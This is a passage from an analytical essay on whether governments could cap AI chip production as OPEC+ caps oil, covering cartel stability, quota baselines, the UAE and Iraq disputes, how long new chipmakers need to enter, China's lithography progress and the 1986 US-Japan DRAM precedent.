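The governments in the right-hand column would have to sign an agreement, since a firm will not give up sales just because a rival promises to do the same. Japan would probably join them, because Japanese companies supply much of the other equipment and many of the materials that fabs use. That makes six governments, far fewer than the 22 members OPEC+ had at the start of 2026. Including Taiwan would be especially difficult, because China claims it as its territory and most states do not recognise it. A treaty that needed both China's and Taiwan's signatures would run into trouble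 even before talks about chips began.

Firms at different steps, such as TSMC and SK Hynix, also don't compete as tin mines do, because they sell different parts of the same product and neither can replace the other. Governments that capped a single step would have to bargain only with the firms at that step, but the choice of step would decide who profits. If governments capped CoWoS packages, TSMC or Nvidia could charge more for each unit, while the HBM makers would sell fewer stacks, with no shortage of HBM to raise the price. A cap on HBM would favour the memory makers.

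### How patient producers have to be

Economists often model the choice to cheat as a game that producers repeat every period. In the simplest version, each producer keeps to its quota as long as all the others do. If anyone overproduces, they all return to competition permanently. A producer considering cheating weighs one very profitable period against lower profits in every later one.

With ten producers in the metal example, each earns $250 a period under the quota. If one cheats while the other nine keep to 5 tonnes each, its most profitable output is 27.5 tonnes, which lowers the price to $37.50 and earns it about $756. From the next period on, all ten compete and each earns about $83. Compared with keeping to the quota, the cheat gains $506 once and then loses $167 in every later period.

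Whether this is worthwhile depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of a dollar that arrives one period later. Losing $167 in every later period is equivalent to losing $167 × δ/(1 − δ) today, which equals $506 when δ is about 0.75. A producer with a higher discount factor cares more about the future and keeps to the quota.

The same steps work for any number of equal producers, *n*, when demand falls in a straight line. Let *A* be the difference between the highest price any buyer would pay and the cost of a tonne ($100 in the example). Per period, each producer earns:

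- *A*²/4*n* under the quota that is most profitable for the group;
- *A*²(*n* + 1)²/16*n*² in the period when it cheats;
- *A*²/(*n* + 1)² once everyone competes.

Restraint holds if δ is at least the gain from cheating divided by the difference between the cheat's profit and the competitive profit. After simplification, the condition is

δ ≥ (*n* + 1)² / ((*n* + 1)² + 4*n*).

The minimum is 0.53 for two producers, 0.57 for three, 0.75 for ten and 0.86 for 22.

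Even 0.86 is not very demanding. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a dollar next year is worth about 91 cents today, so 22 equal producers who caught every cheat within a year could sustain a quota. Having fewer producers helps when detection is slow or the future is uncertain. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents, three producers can sustain a quota even when cheating goes unnoticed for five years, while 22 can do so only if they catch it within about a year and a half. If there is also a 20% chance each year that the agreement will end for an unrelated reason, next year's dollar is in effect worth only 72 cents, which is still enough for three producers to sustain a quota but not for ten.

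This matters for AI because some governments may expect the competition to be decided soon. A government that thought two more years of unrestricted chips would give it a lasting lead would put little weight on what happened afterwards. Its discount factor might then be too low to sustain a cap even between two parties.

### Tight caps and unequal producers

The comparison between three producers and 22 overstates the difference between chips and oil, because oil production is concentrated in a few OPEC+ members. Saudi Arabia and Russia together had more than half of the total OPEC+ production target in March 2026, and many members had tiny targets. Economists measure such concentration by squaring each producer's share, adding up the squares and dividing one by the total. The result is the number of equal producers that would be as concentrated. It is 5.7 for the 18 OPEC+ members with targets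 in March, as listed by Halabi, Itayim and Calik of the energy-market publisher Argus Media, compared with 2.6 for the HBM makers and about 1.9 for the contract chipmakers. With six equal producers the minimum discount factor is 0.67, much closer to the 0.57 for three. This is a rough guide, since the discount-factor formula is strictly valid only for equal producers.

The formula also assumes that the quota is the one that earns the group the most. Governments would choose a safety cap for other reasons and might set it much lower. Three producers in the metal example would make 75 tonnes in competition and earn $625 each. Their required patience rises steeply as the cap gets tighter:

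| Total cap (tonnes) | Profit per producer | Minimum discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $833 | 0.57 |
| 40 | $800 | 0.76 |
| 30 | $700 | 0.92 |
| under 25 | less than $625 | none is high enough |

Below 25 tonnes the three would earn more by competing, so the threat of a return to competition no longer deters them from exceeding the cap. In this model the threshold is always the competitive output divided by the number of producers. Two producers cannot sustain a cut of more than half, while ten can sustain a cut of up to nine tenths if they are patient enough. When there are only a few firms, they already hold back output for their own benefit, so they have less to gain from a further cut, as Sastry and colleagues noted of chipmakers. A deep cut would need legal penalties, or governments that valued safety enough to accept the loss.

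The model also doesn't describe a market led by TSMC, in which one producer is many times larger than the rest. In such a market, the small producers have much more reason to exceed their quotas than the leader does. Suppose a leader has 40 of the 50 permitted tonnes and two followers have 5 each. The leader earns $2,000 and can add at most $25 by exceeding its quota, because the extra output lowers the price of everything it sells. If one follower doubles its output to 10 tonnes, its profit rises from $250 to $450, and the leader loses $200, a tenth of its profit.

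The leader also has to punish the cheat, and it bears most of the loss. To push the cheat's profit back to $250, the leader would have to raise its own output to 60 tonnes, which would lower the price to $35. The leader would lose another $300 each period, and the follower that had kept to its quota would lose half its profit, which would fall from $250 to $125. A leader might prefer to tolerate some cheating, as Saudi Arabia did for several years before it raised output in 1985.

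Cartel members usually punish cheating by raising their own output, as Saudi Arabia has done in oil. TSMC is poorly placed to do the same, because its advanced lines are already full and it could not flood the market at short notice. A flood of accelerators would also defeat the purpose of the cap. Governments would therefore need a different penalty, such as cutting off a cheat's supply of chipmaking machines.

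Followers may be less of a threat to a cap in chips than in the example, at least for a while. A small foundry cannot double its leading-edge output within a few months, and Samsung's low share reflects difficulties with its manufacturing process as much as any restraint. Samsung would be more tempted to raise output as its fabs improved.

### Concentration and exit

The tin and coffee schemes both covered most of the market at first but still failed, as producers outside them expanded in response to the higher price. The World Bank observes that the early successes had few members, which gives some support to the idea that small numbers help. But those agreements were also limited in scope, so it is unclear how much either factor mattered.

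Having few producers also changes what happens when one leaves. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), the third-largest producer in OPEC+, left on 1 May 2026 after almost 60 years in OPEC. It had complained about its share for years. In 2021 it refused to sign an extension of production cuts because its baseline dated from 2018, before it had spent billions of dollars on new capacity, according to Semafor's *The UAE's OPEC exit is no surprise* (2026). The alliance agreed in 2024 to raise the UAE's allowance to 3.5 million barrels a day, but the state oil company, ADNOC, kept expanding. In March 2026 the UAE had a target of 3.41 million barrels a day and said it could produce 4.85 million.

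*What Does the UAE's Departure Mean for OPEC+?* (Connelly, 2026) expresses the imbalance in relative terms. The UAE used an average of 66% of its capacity in 2025, down from 73% in 2021, while Saudi Arabia used 77% and Kuwait 84%. The UAE's percentages depend on how much it could really produce. By 2024 ADNOC was already claiming a capacity of 4.85 million barrels a day, which Bloomberg's *OPEC+ Reopens the Fraught Debate Over Its Members' Oil Production Capacity* (2024) put at almost a third more than OPEC's last assessment. That implies OPEC's figure was about 3.7 million, in which case the UAE would have been using over 90% of its capacity at its March target. Since leaving, the UAE has reportedly raised output to record levels, which gives its own figure some support.

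Analysts disagree about how much the quota mattered. Wael Mahdi, who wrote the Semafor article, thinks the UAE left because compliance cost more than membership was worth. Halabi and colleagues think the UAE wanted freedom from negotiated ceilings more than it wanted a higher ceiling. They also describe a broader rift with Saudi Arabia over Yemen, Sudan, Israel and the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran. The timing gives their view some support, because the UAE left while OPEC+ was reviewing its members' capacity, and that review could have raised the UAE's quota for 2027.

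OPEC+ survived the loss of the UAE, whose target had been about 9% of the alliance's total. Two days after the UAE left, seven of the remaining members met and agreed to increase output further. The UAE could therefore leave and still benefit if the others kept restraining supply. As Connelly points out, its exit hurt the remaining members both by reducing the production under quotas and by increasing the competing production outside the quotas.

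A chip cap could not lose a major producer this way and still work. If Taiwan left, most leading-edge production would leave with it. If South Korea left, so would firms with more than four fifths of HBM revenue. That gives each of them a reason to stay as well as a reason to make demands. Taiwan could not expand its output while others limited theirs, because too little production would remain under the cap for it to continue. If Taiwan preferred a cap to no cap, its threat to leave would be partly a bluff, though other governments might concede large quotas to avoid testing it. A country with a small share, such as China at present, is closer to the UAE's position, because it could stay outside and increase its share while the others kept to their limits.

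### The OPEC+ capacity review

OPEC+ ministers hoped to settle the argument about shares by measuring capacity. In November 2025 they approved a yearly assessment of each member's maximum sustainable capacity, to serve as the baseline for output targets from 2027. Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) defines this capacity as the average number of barrels a day that a country can reach within 90 days and sustain for a full year, allowing for planned maintenance.

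The ministers could not apply one method to every member. An American consultancy, DeGolyer and MacNaughton, was to assess the capacity of most members, but not Russia, Iran or Venezuela, which were under US sanctions. A firm from outside the United States was to assess Russia and Venezuela, and Iran's figure would be its average output from August to October 2026. The review was due by the end of September but slipped to mid-November. The war had delayed projects to expand capacity, and some countries had not submitted their data, according to The Straits Times' *OPEC+ delays oil capacity review after Iran war disrupts expansion plans*.

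Iraq objected when the preliminary results reached members. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that the consultants had put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day. Fakti.bg's *Iraq disputes OPEC+ assessment of its oil capacity* gives Iraq's own figure as 5.2 million, while UA.News' *Iraq rejects OPEC+ assessment of its production capacity* gives it as around 6 million. Both articles also include an estimate from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly oil-importing countries. The day after the ministers met, an Iraqi deputy prime minister said the country was seeking a quota of 5.9 million, according to Khaleej Times' *Iraq in talks with Opec to raise oil quota* (2026).

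| Iraq, late 2026 | Million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| Quota | 4.43 |
| October output, according to OPEC's outside sources | 4.49 |
| October output, according to Iraq | 4.89 |
| Capacity, according to the IEA | 4.87 |
| Capacity, according to the consultants | 4.9 |
| Capacity, according to Iraq | 5.2 to about 6 |
| Quota Iraq is seeking | 5.9 |

Iraq reported producing almost 400,000 barrels a day more than outside observers found, which put it 10% over quota by its own figures. A country that exceeds its quota usually has a reason to underreport, but a capacity review can reverse that incentive, because high output supports a claim to high capacity. Iraq's oil minister still said the country was complying because its exports were within the limit, although the quota applies to production.

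Kazakhstan also called its assessment too low. In October it produced about 8% more than its quota, according to UA.News' *Kazakhstan asks OPEC+ to raise its oil capacity assessment*. Countries with declining production fell short of their quotas. Russia produced 8.4 million barrels a day in October against a quota of almost 10 million. Jorge Leon of the consultancy Rystad Energy thinks any member with a shortfall can plausibly call it temporary, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets*. Members could easily agree to a review that only raised baselines, but their quotas have to add up to a total.

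At their meeting on 29 November 2026, the ministers endorsed the assessments as a reference for 2027. They also let members continue talks with the consultants until the end of March, and put off new output targets until 6 June 2027 unless market conditions allowed an earlier decision. Delegates said existing targets would stay in place for the first quarter. Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas* notes that the alliance did not publish each country's capacity figures.

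The next day, Al-Monitor's *Iraq leans toward OPEC suspension after capacity review dispute* (2026) carried a Reuters report that Iraq was leaning towards suspending its membership. Iraq's oil ministry denied it and called the objection "purely technical", according to Yeni Şafak's *Iraq denies plans to leave or suspend OPEC membership*. Earlier in the year, Iraq had threatened to leave and then withdrawn the threat, so this may have been another bargaining move.

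The war makes 2026 an unusual year. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz was disrupted, so several Gulf producers could not export as much as their quotas allowed. In March, Iraq produced only 1.7 million barrels a day. Ministers still fought over shares that some of them could not fully use at the time, because they expected those shares to matter later.

### How capacity-based quotas reward building

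Suppose one member of a group can produce 5 million barrels a day and the others can produce 35 million between them. They agree to produce 32 million in total, which is 80% of their combined capacity. Each member's quota is 80% of its own capacity, so the first member gets 4 million.

Now the member adds 1 million barrels a day of capacity, and the consultants recognise it. Total capacity rises to 41 million, every member's quota becomes 78% of its capacity, and this member's quota rises to almost 4.7 million. The other members lose nearly 700,000 barrels a day between them, though their capacity hasn't changed. The member could get the same result without drilling any wells if it persuaded the consultants that the extra capacity already existed. If every member exaggerates its capacity by a fifth, all the quotas stay where they were. If this member tells the truth while the others exaggerate,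 its quota falls from 4 million to 3.4 million.

Iraq has more at stake. Its quota is about 90% of the capacity that the consultants found. If they accepted a capacity of 6 million barrels a day and that percentage stayed the same, the quota would rise by about 1 million barrels a day.

Good auditors can limit exaggerated claims of capacity, but producers are still rewarded for building real capacity. Saudi Arabia's energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, presented this as an advantage, saying the process "rewards those who invest". It may be one for oil exporters, since spare capacity lets them respond to emergencies. Reuters' *New OPEC+ Production Mechanism Will Help Stabilise Markets, Saudi Energy Minister Says* (2025) also reports that African members with declining capacity were resisting quota cuts.

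A chip cap with the same rule would encourage governments to build fabs that the cap then kept partly idle. Unlike idle oil wells, those fabs would be dangerous because they would give a state much the same chance of breakout as the chip stockpiles that worry Scher and colleagues. Breakout would be slower, though, since chips take months to make.

Fabs would be easier to audit than oilfields because they depend on machines that people can count. Members would therefore quarrel less over how much capacity each one has, but they could still disagree about whether quotas should be based on capacity.

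### What baseline chipmakers would accept

The main alternative is to divide the cap by past output, but the firms would want different base periods. TSMC would want a recent one. Its share of contract chipmaking grew from 70.2% to 72.5% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and it received almost 79% of the revenue that the ten largest foundries added in that quarter, according to UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準*. Samsung would want an earlier period, because its foundry share was 12.4% at the start of 2023, more than twice its share in mid-2026, according to UDN's *中芯進逼三星搶當晶圓二哥 全球排名恐將洗牌*.

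If governments divided a cap on HBM by revenue, moving the base period by three months would be enough to cause a dispute. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 would give SK Hynix 58% of the cap and Samsung 21%, while second-quarter revenue would give them 50% and 33%. Samsung may even have overtaken SK Hynix in the third quarter, with estimated sales of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. The investment firm Bernstein based that estimate on Korean export statistics, as reported in Kwon (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*.

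Like an oil exporter, SK Hynix could answer that its fall was temporary. According to the TrendForce analysis that Kwon describes, a signal problem delayed customers' approval of its newest HBM, and the company moved some production capacity to ordinary memory in the meantime. Such moves would also make a memory maker's HBM capacity hard to define. A company could argue that lines now making ordinary DRAM should count because it could switch them to HBM later.

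Governments would also have to decide whether a chip counts towards the quota of the country where it is made or the country where the fab's owner has its headquarters. TSMC already makes Nvidia chips in Arizona and has committed $265 billion to expanding in the United States. If quotas went by location, each fab that TSMC opened there would strengthen the American claim to a share of the cap and weaken Taiwan's. If they went by ownership, chips from TSMC's American fabs would count towards Taiwan's quota. Oil exporters rarely face this problem, because companies cannot move an oilfield to another country.

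China would find almost any baseline from recent years hard to accept. SMIC and two other large Chinese foundries had 8.5% of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, down from about 9.7% in 2022, much of it from older processes. China's share of leading-edge output is smaller still. A quota based on that share would give legal force to a gap that the Chinese government is spending heavily to close. The UAE objected to a three-year-old baseline after expanding its oil capacity, and China would have a similar complaint as soon as the cap began.

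A baseline that counted planned capacity would suit China better, but it would also encourage chipmakers to build more. Other producers are already expanding. ASML expects demand for its machines to exceed what it can supply in 2027 and 2028, and some customers are asking about deliveries in 2029 and 2030, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). If chipmakers learned that future quotas would depend on capacity, they would have another reason to order early, because their orders would help them claim a share of the cap. Export controls currently prevent China from buying ASML's EUV machines, so it would probably demand either access to them or a quota that did not depend on them.

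Governments could choose a cut-off date before talks began and refuse to count anything built later. That would remove the incentive to build just to win a larger quota, but only if firms and states believed governments would keep to the date. OPEC+ eventually raised the UAE's allowance, which showed its members that new capacity could win a larger share. A cut-off date would also lose credibility faster in chips than in oil as it aged. Contract chipmaking revenue grew 36% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint, and at that rate it would be two and a half times as large after three years.

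Two simpler designs would avoid much of this bargaining. A complete halt, such as the moratorium that Barnett and colleagues outline, would leave no output to divide, but Taiwan and South Korea would lose far more income than countries that make few chips and would probably ask for compensation. If governments instead limited packaging at TSMC alone, they would not have to divide shares among producers. However, Nvidia and TSMC's other customers would compete for the remaining packages, and Samsung and Intel would have a strong incentive to offer them more packaging.

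## How long it takes a new producer to enter

High prices brought Brazilian tin mines and American shale producers into the market, and supply from such outside producers weakened more commodity agreements than anything else. Advocates of a chip cap expect less outside supply, because leading-edge chipmaking is so hard to learn that copying the supply chain could take more than a decade.

Most new producers can buy the machines they need instead of developing them. An established chipmaker can then open another fab in three or four years, while a newcomer needs perhaps six or seven because it also has to learn to use the machines. A country that cannot buy EUV machines has to develop its own, and would probably need a decade or more to reach large-scale production. China is in that position, but it already makes less advanced AI chips without EUV.

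### What an entrant has to build, buy and learn

TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. The company had a proven process and could send experienced engineers from Taiwan, so a less experienced company would need longer.

The best public figure for a newcomer's costs comes from Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 to make leading-edge chips. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan’s government and private investors* puts the total investment Rapidus needs at about ¥4 trillion ($25 billion) to produce roughly 25,000 wafers a month. That is about $1 million for each wafer of monthly capacity.

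Much of the money goes on EUV machines, which cost well over $200 million each. ASML makes only about 70 a year, according to The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*. Samsung recently ordered about 20 for a single fab. A year's output would fill only three or four orders of that size, so a new buyer would have to wait even if it had enough money.

A finished fab may produce few working chips at first. In the simplest model of yield, defects land on the wafer at random, and the share of chips without any defect is exp(−*A* × *D*), where *A* is the chip's area in square centimetres and *D* is the average number of defects per square centimetre. Large AI processors cover about 8 square centimetres, so they are much more likely to contain a defect than a phone chip of about 1 square centimetre.

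| Defects per square centimetre | Working chips, area 1 cm² | Working chips, area 8 cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |

A newcomer could therefore make phone chips at a tolerable cost while almost all its AI processors failed. Real yields are better than the model predicts because designers include spare circuits and switch off damaged ones. They can also build an accelerator from several smaller chips.

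Companies that already make HBM can expand output more easily, because they can switch lines over from ordinary memory. Expansion is still expensive. SK Hynix has committed 11.9 trillion won (almost $9 billion) to EUV machines alone for two memory sites. A DRAM maker new to HBM also has to master the stacking process and then win accelerator designers' approval. China's CXMT has yet to take a noticeable share of HBM revenue.

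Advanced packaging is probably the quickest step to expand. Its wiring is coarser than the chips' own, so it does not need EUV machines. TSMC roughly doubled its CoWoS capacity in 2024. New producers would therefore enter faster under a cap on packaging than under a cap on leading-edge wafers.

The cost of skilled staff is harder to estimate. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Korea Herald that controlling stray particles and managing the hydrogen inside an EUV machine takes decades of know-how. A new producer can hire or borrow engineers who have some of this know-how. IBM has about ten engineers at Rapidus's plant, and the Chinese EUV project has reportedly recruited former ASML engineers.

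### A newcomer that can buy what it needs

Rapidus has had nearly every advantage a new chipmaker could want. It plans to make 2-nanometre chips, the generation TSMC now produces. IBM supplied the transistor design, and ASML sold it EUV machines. According to Tech Times' *Rapidus Gets ¥150B as Japan Shifts From Chip Subsidies to Direct Ownership* (2026), government support is on course to exceed ¥3 trillion by the end of fiscal 2027. Private companies had invested ¥167.6 billion.

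Rapidus opened a pilot line in April 2025 and demonstrated working transistors that July. It plans to start mass production at 6,000 wafers a month and reach 25,000 a month within a year. In November 2026, a company spokesperson said production was still due to start in the second half of fiscal 2027 (October 2027 to March 2028), according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026).

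Ten days later, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) described a problem that could delay Rapidus. SRAM is the fast memory built into a processor. Each memory cell consists of several closely matched transistors, and a processor needs huge numbers of cells, so a company can make good individual transistors and still fail to make working SRAM. Rapidus keeps its development results confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the problem is.

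If Rapidus keeps to its date, it will start production between five and six years after its founding and take up to another year to reach the planned volume. This schedule depends on foreign machines, a foreign process and a government willing to pay. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) found that the company still had no customer committed to buying in volume in July. A cap would help it find one, since buyers who could not get chips from TSMC would be more willing to try an unproven supplier.

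A standard wafer has room for about 60 large AI processors. If 45% of them worked, a fab of this size, making 25,000 wafers a month, would yield about 8 million processors a year, enough for 4 million accelerators with two processors each. That is about a fifth of the world stock of frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten reported in 2026. The fab would also need HBM and packaging for all those processors, so a cap on either could stop it from filling the gap.

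If Japan joined the cap, the cap would cover Rapidus's output, so that output would not count as leakage. But Japan would want a quota for Rapidus, which has no past production on which to base one.

### China's separate chain

Export controls bar ASML from selling extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China. The Dutch government blocked the sale of one in 2019, under American pressure. Chinese fabs rely instead on immersion DUV machines, an older type that focuses deep ultraviolet light through a layer of water. These machines can print features for 28-nanometre chips in one exposure. Fabs can make 7-nanometre chips by repeating the exposure, a technique called multipatterning, but each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of error.

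*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) gives 7 nanometres as China's most advanced process. TSMC began producing 7-nanometre chips in 2018. The Korea Herald mentions Chinese claims of capabilities close to 3 nanometres but puts most of the country's cutting-edge output at around 7.

SMIC's ability to make 7-nanometre chips is well established, but the number China makes is much less certain. AllMind AI's *Korean Expert Predicts "Chinese ASML" by 2030* summarises a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the Hua Hong group is preparing a second 7-nanometre line, with a planned initial capacity of several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

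Estimates of Huawei's output are also uncertain. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. A low figure would seem to justify those controls, and the estimate is now more than a year old. Some private analysts put the number several times higher.

The supply of memory may limit production of Chinese accelerators as much as the supply of processors does. In September 2025 Huawei said it would use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) of its own design in accelerators from early 2026. The announcement is good evidence that Huawei wants to stop depending on foreign HBM, but only weak evidence that it can make enough itself.

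#### Machines for the older process

China's next step is to make its own immersion DUV machines. *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that a Shanghai company delivered the first five in July 2026 and that chipmakers had begun testing them. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) cites two unnamed people who told The Information that mass production had begun and that SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT would receive machines in 2026. ASML's shares fell by more than 7% on the news.

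Low and colleagues, writing a month before the article, forecast that large-scale commercial production of 7-nanometre chips on Chinese immersion DUV machines would come in the mid-2030s. The article treats these first deliveries as evidence against that forecast. They make an earlier date more likely, especially if the machines pass their tests at 28 nanometres, but they do not refute a forecast about large-scale production. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with 130 from ASML.

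#### The EUV prototype

The evidence for a Chinese EUV machine comes mainly from a Reuters investigation in late 2025, which Jacobs summarises in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. People familiar with the project told Reuters that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025, partly with components from older ASML machines. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not made working chips. One difficulty was that the Chinese institute responsible for the mirrors still could not match the precision of ASML's supplier, Carl Zeiss.

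Later reports add little. In August 2026 James still described the prototype as having made no chips. In October Richard Yu, a Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), a Russian news report. Jo (2026) was sceptical of Chinese claims made later that month in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, raises the possibility that earlier Chinese announcements about lithography were partly posturing.

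Forecasts of Chinese EUV seem to disagree widely, but much of the difference comes from what they are forecasting.

| Source of the forecast | What it refers to | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Official Chinese target, according to Reuters' sources | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel, chip analyst, in 2026 | Machines not yet ready for commercial use | by 2030 |
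| Ahn Jin-ho | High-volume manufacturing | unlikely within a decade |
| Low and colleagues | Large-scale commercial production at 5 nanometres or better | late 2030s |

Low and colleagues base their date for commercial EUV production in China on ASML's history. ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, but commercial production with EUV began only in 2019. If China also took 13 years from its 2025 prototype, it would reach commercial production in 2038.

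ASML is the only company that has developed commercial EUV machines, so the forecast for China rests on a single case. Chinese engineers can copy solutions that ASML had to discover, and the state treats the project as a priority. But ASML buys from 5,100 suppliers and each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and China has to replace much of that network. Nikon and Canon, which once dominated lithography, never succeeded with EUV. China could plausibly take several years less than ASML did, but producing a working chip in 2030 would not mean it had done so.

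The effect of a cap on AI chips would depend partly on when China builds its first EUV machine, but Chinese companies already make accelerators at 7 nanometres. These use more power and do less work than the best foreign chips, but if governments froze production elsewhere, making more of them would still add to the world's computing power. Chinese-made DUV machines could raise production of these chips years before a Chinese EUV machine was ready.

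### How much of a cut outsiders would replace

Leakage depends on how much of the market the cap covers and how strongly buyers and outside producers respond to price. Suppose the cap raises the price of AI chips by 1%. Buyers then purchase *e*% less, where *e* is the elasticity of demand, written as a positive number. Producers outside the cap make *f*% more, where *f* is their elasticity of supply.

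If the capped producers have a share *s* of the market, outsiders have 1 − *s*, and their extra output equals (1 − *s*)*f*% of the market. Since total sales fall by *e*%, the capped producers must have cut output by the sum of the two, (1 − *s*)*f* + *e*. Leakage is the part of that cut that outsiders replace:

leakage = (1 − *s*)*f* / ((1 − *s*)*f* + *e*).

With *e* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.3, leakage is 64% if the cap covers 40% of the market and 13% if it covers 95%. These elasticities are illustrative, not estimates for AI chips, and the formula is accurate only for small changes. The comparison still shows why a cap that includes TSMC and the HBM makers would initially leak much less than an oil agreement that leaves out more than half of world production.

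The advantage shrinks over time because *f* grows. In the first few months, outsiders can do little more than run their existing fabs harder. After several years they can build new fabs, and eventually they may be able to make their own machines.

| Elasticity of outside supply (*f*), with *e* = 0.1 | Leakage if the cap covers 40% | Leakage if the cap covers 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 64% | 13% |
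| 1 | 86% | 33% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% |

Slow entry therefore delays leakage but does not prevent it. Wider coverage also makes entry more profitable, because fewer outside producers are left to fill the gap and each can charge more. In the first row, a cut equal to 1% of the market raises the price by 3.6% when the cap covers 40%, and by 8.7% when it covers 95%.

Buyers have more time to adjust too. If *e* rose tenfold along with *f*, leakage at 95% coverage would stay at 13%. But buyers would adjust partly by using better algorithms that need fewer chips, which would do little to help a cap slow AI.

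The formula also counts only the extra output that a higher price causes. China subsidises chipmaking for strategic reasons, and much of its growth would happen without a cap. That growth would still reduce the cap's coverage. If capped producers held output at 95 units a year while outsiders started at 5 and doubled their output every two years, the outsiders would overtake them after about eight and a half years.

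### Japan's guidance to its memory makers

The nearest precedent for a cap on AI chip output is from the late 1980s, when the Japanese government told its memory-chip makers to produce less. American chipmakers had accused Japanese companies of dumping, or selling chips abroad at unfairly low prices, and in July 1986 the two governments reached an agreement to stop it. The US Commerce Department set a minimum price for each Japanese company based on that company's costs, and Japan promised to prevent sales to the United States below that price. Under the agreement's text, in The Wire China's *Japan US Semiconductor Agreement* (2024), exporters were also to submit cost and price data to Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI).

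Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, describes how MITI, which could not easily dictate prices, tried to raise them by limiting supply. The ministry published forecasts to guide production and in February 1987 recommended a 10% cut in output. It had no legal power to enforce the cut, though an uncooperative company's export licences might take longer to arrive.

Companies evaded MITI's guidance at first, and cheap chips kept reaching other countries. In April 1987 the United States imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. Irwin thinks the tariffs persuaded the companies to follow the guidance more closely. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Eases Production Curb on Computer Chips*, two rounds of cuts reduced Japan's memory output by 20%.

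The full cuts lasted only a few months. By June customers feared a shortage, and some were ordering more chips than they needed. MITI then let companies make 10% more of the 256K DRAM, the standard memory chip of the time, and almost 50% more of its successor, the 1-megabit chip.

#### Prices

The price of a 256K DRAM rose almost 60%, from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, although such chips usually became cheaper every year. Irwin attributes the rise mainly to a boom in computer sales and to the production cuts, which had also discouraged investment in new capacity. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that some analysts blamed the industry's normal cycle more than the agreement. Nobody has cleanly separated the two effects, but the cuts were clearly profitable. Market analysts estimated that Japanese companies made $1.2 billion in profit on 1-megabit chips in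 1988.

The agreement also covered EPROMs, a type of memory that keeps its contents without power, but their price did not surge. Irwin explains that American companies had never left that market and the Japanese share was much smaller. The leakage formula predicts this result when a restriction covers less of the market.

#### Who filled the gap

Producers outside Japan gained quickly where they already had fabs. Victor deDios, an analyst at the research firm Dataquest, expected Japan's share of the 256K market to fall from 82% in 1986 to 62% by the end of 1987. He also thought other producers had by then reached the limit of what they could make. But Japan's total share of ordinary DRAM stayed above 70% until about 1990. Its companies were moving on to 1-megabit chips, so the fall in their 256K share probably overstates their overall loss to other producers.

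Few new American producers entered the DRAM market. Micron's sales rose sixfold between 1986 and 1988, and Texas Instruments also profited, but both were already making DRAM. In 1989, several large companies tried to set up a joint manufacturer, U.S. Memories. It collapsed within a year because too few buyers would invest in it or promise to buy its chips.

South Korea gained more in the long run. Samsung's share of the world's memory market rose from almost nothing in 1984 to 1.4% in 1986, 5.6% in 1988 and 10.2% in 1993. By 1996 Korean companies together had around 40% of the DRAM market.

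Irwin concludes that higher prices accelerated the entry of Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai. The Los Angeles Times' *A New Force in Chip Wars* also calls South Korea a key beneficiary. But the Korean companies had started moving into memory chips in 1983, three years before the agreement, and they kept gaining long after MITI relaxed its guidance. The agreement made their early years more profitable, but it explains only part of their later success.

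A cap on AI chips might last much longer than MITI's cuts and cause a larger shortage, which would give entrants more time and money. But leading-edge chips are much harder to make now than DRAM was then. Samsung took about a decade to become one of the largest memory makers, even though it could buy the equipment it needed.

### Higher prices against withheld machines

The Korean example supports the objection that a cap would undermine itself, because the shortage it created would raise prices and so fund new fabs. Advocates can reply that governments could block sales of chipmaking machines to newcomers. Japan had that power over Korea, whose chipmakers relied heavily on Japanese equipment, but did not use it. In 1990 the Korean government began a $72 million programme to reduce that dependence.

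A coalition that included the Netherlands, Japan and the United States could refuse to supply any new fab outside the cap. That would be nearly enough to stop a company that planned to buy everything it needed, as Rapidus did. High chip prices would attract investors, but the investors could not buy EUV machines at any price. In the formula, *f* would stay close to zero for such entrants as long as the coalition held together.

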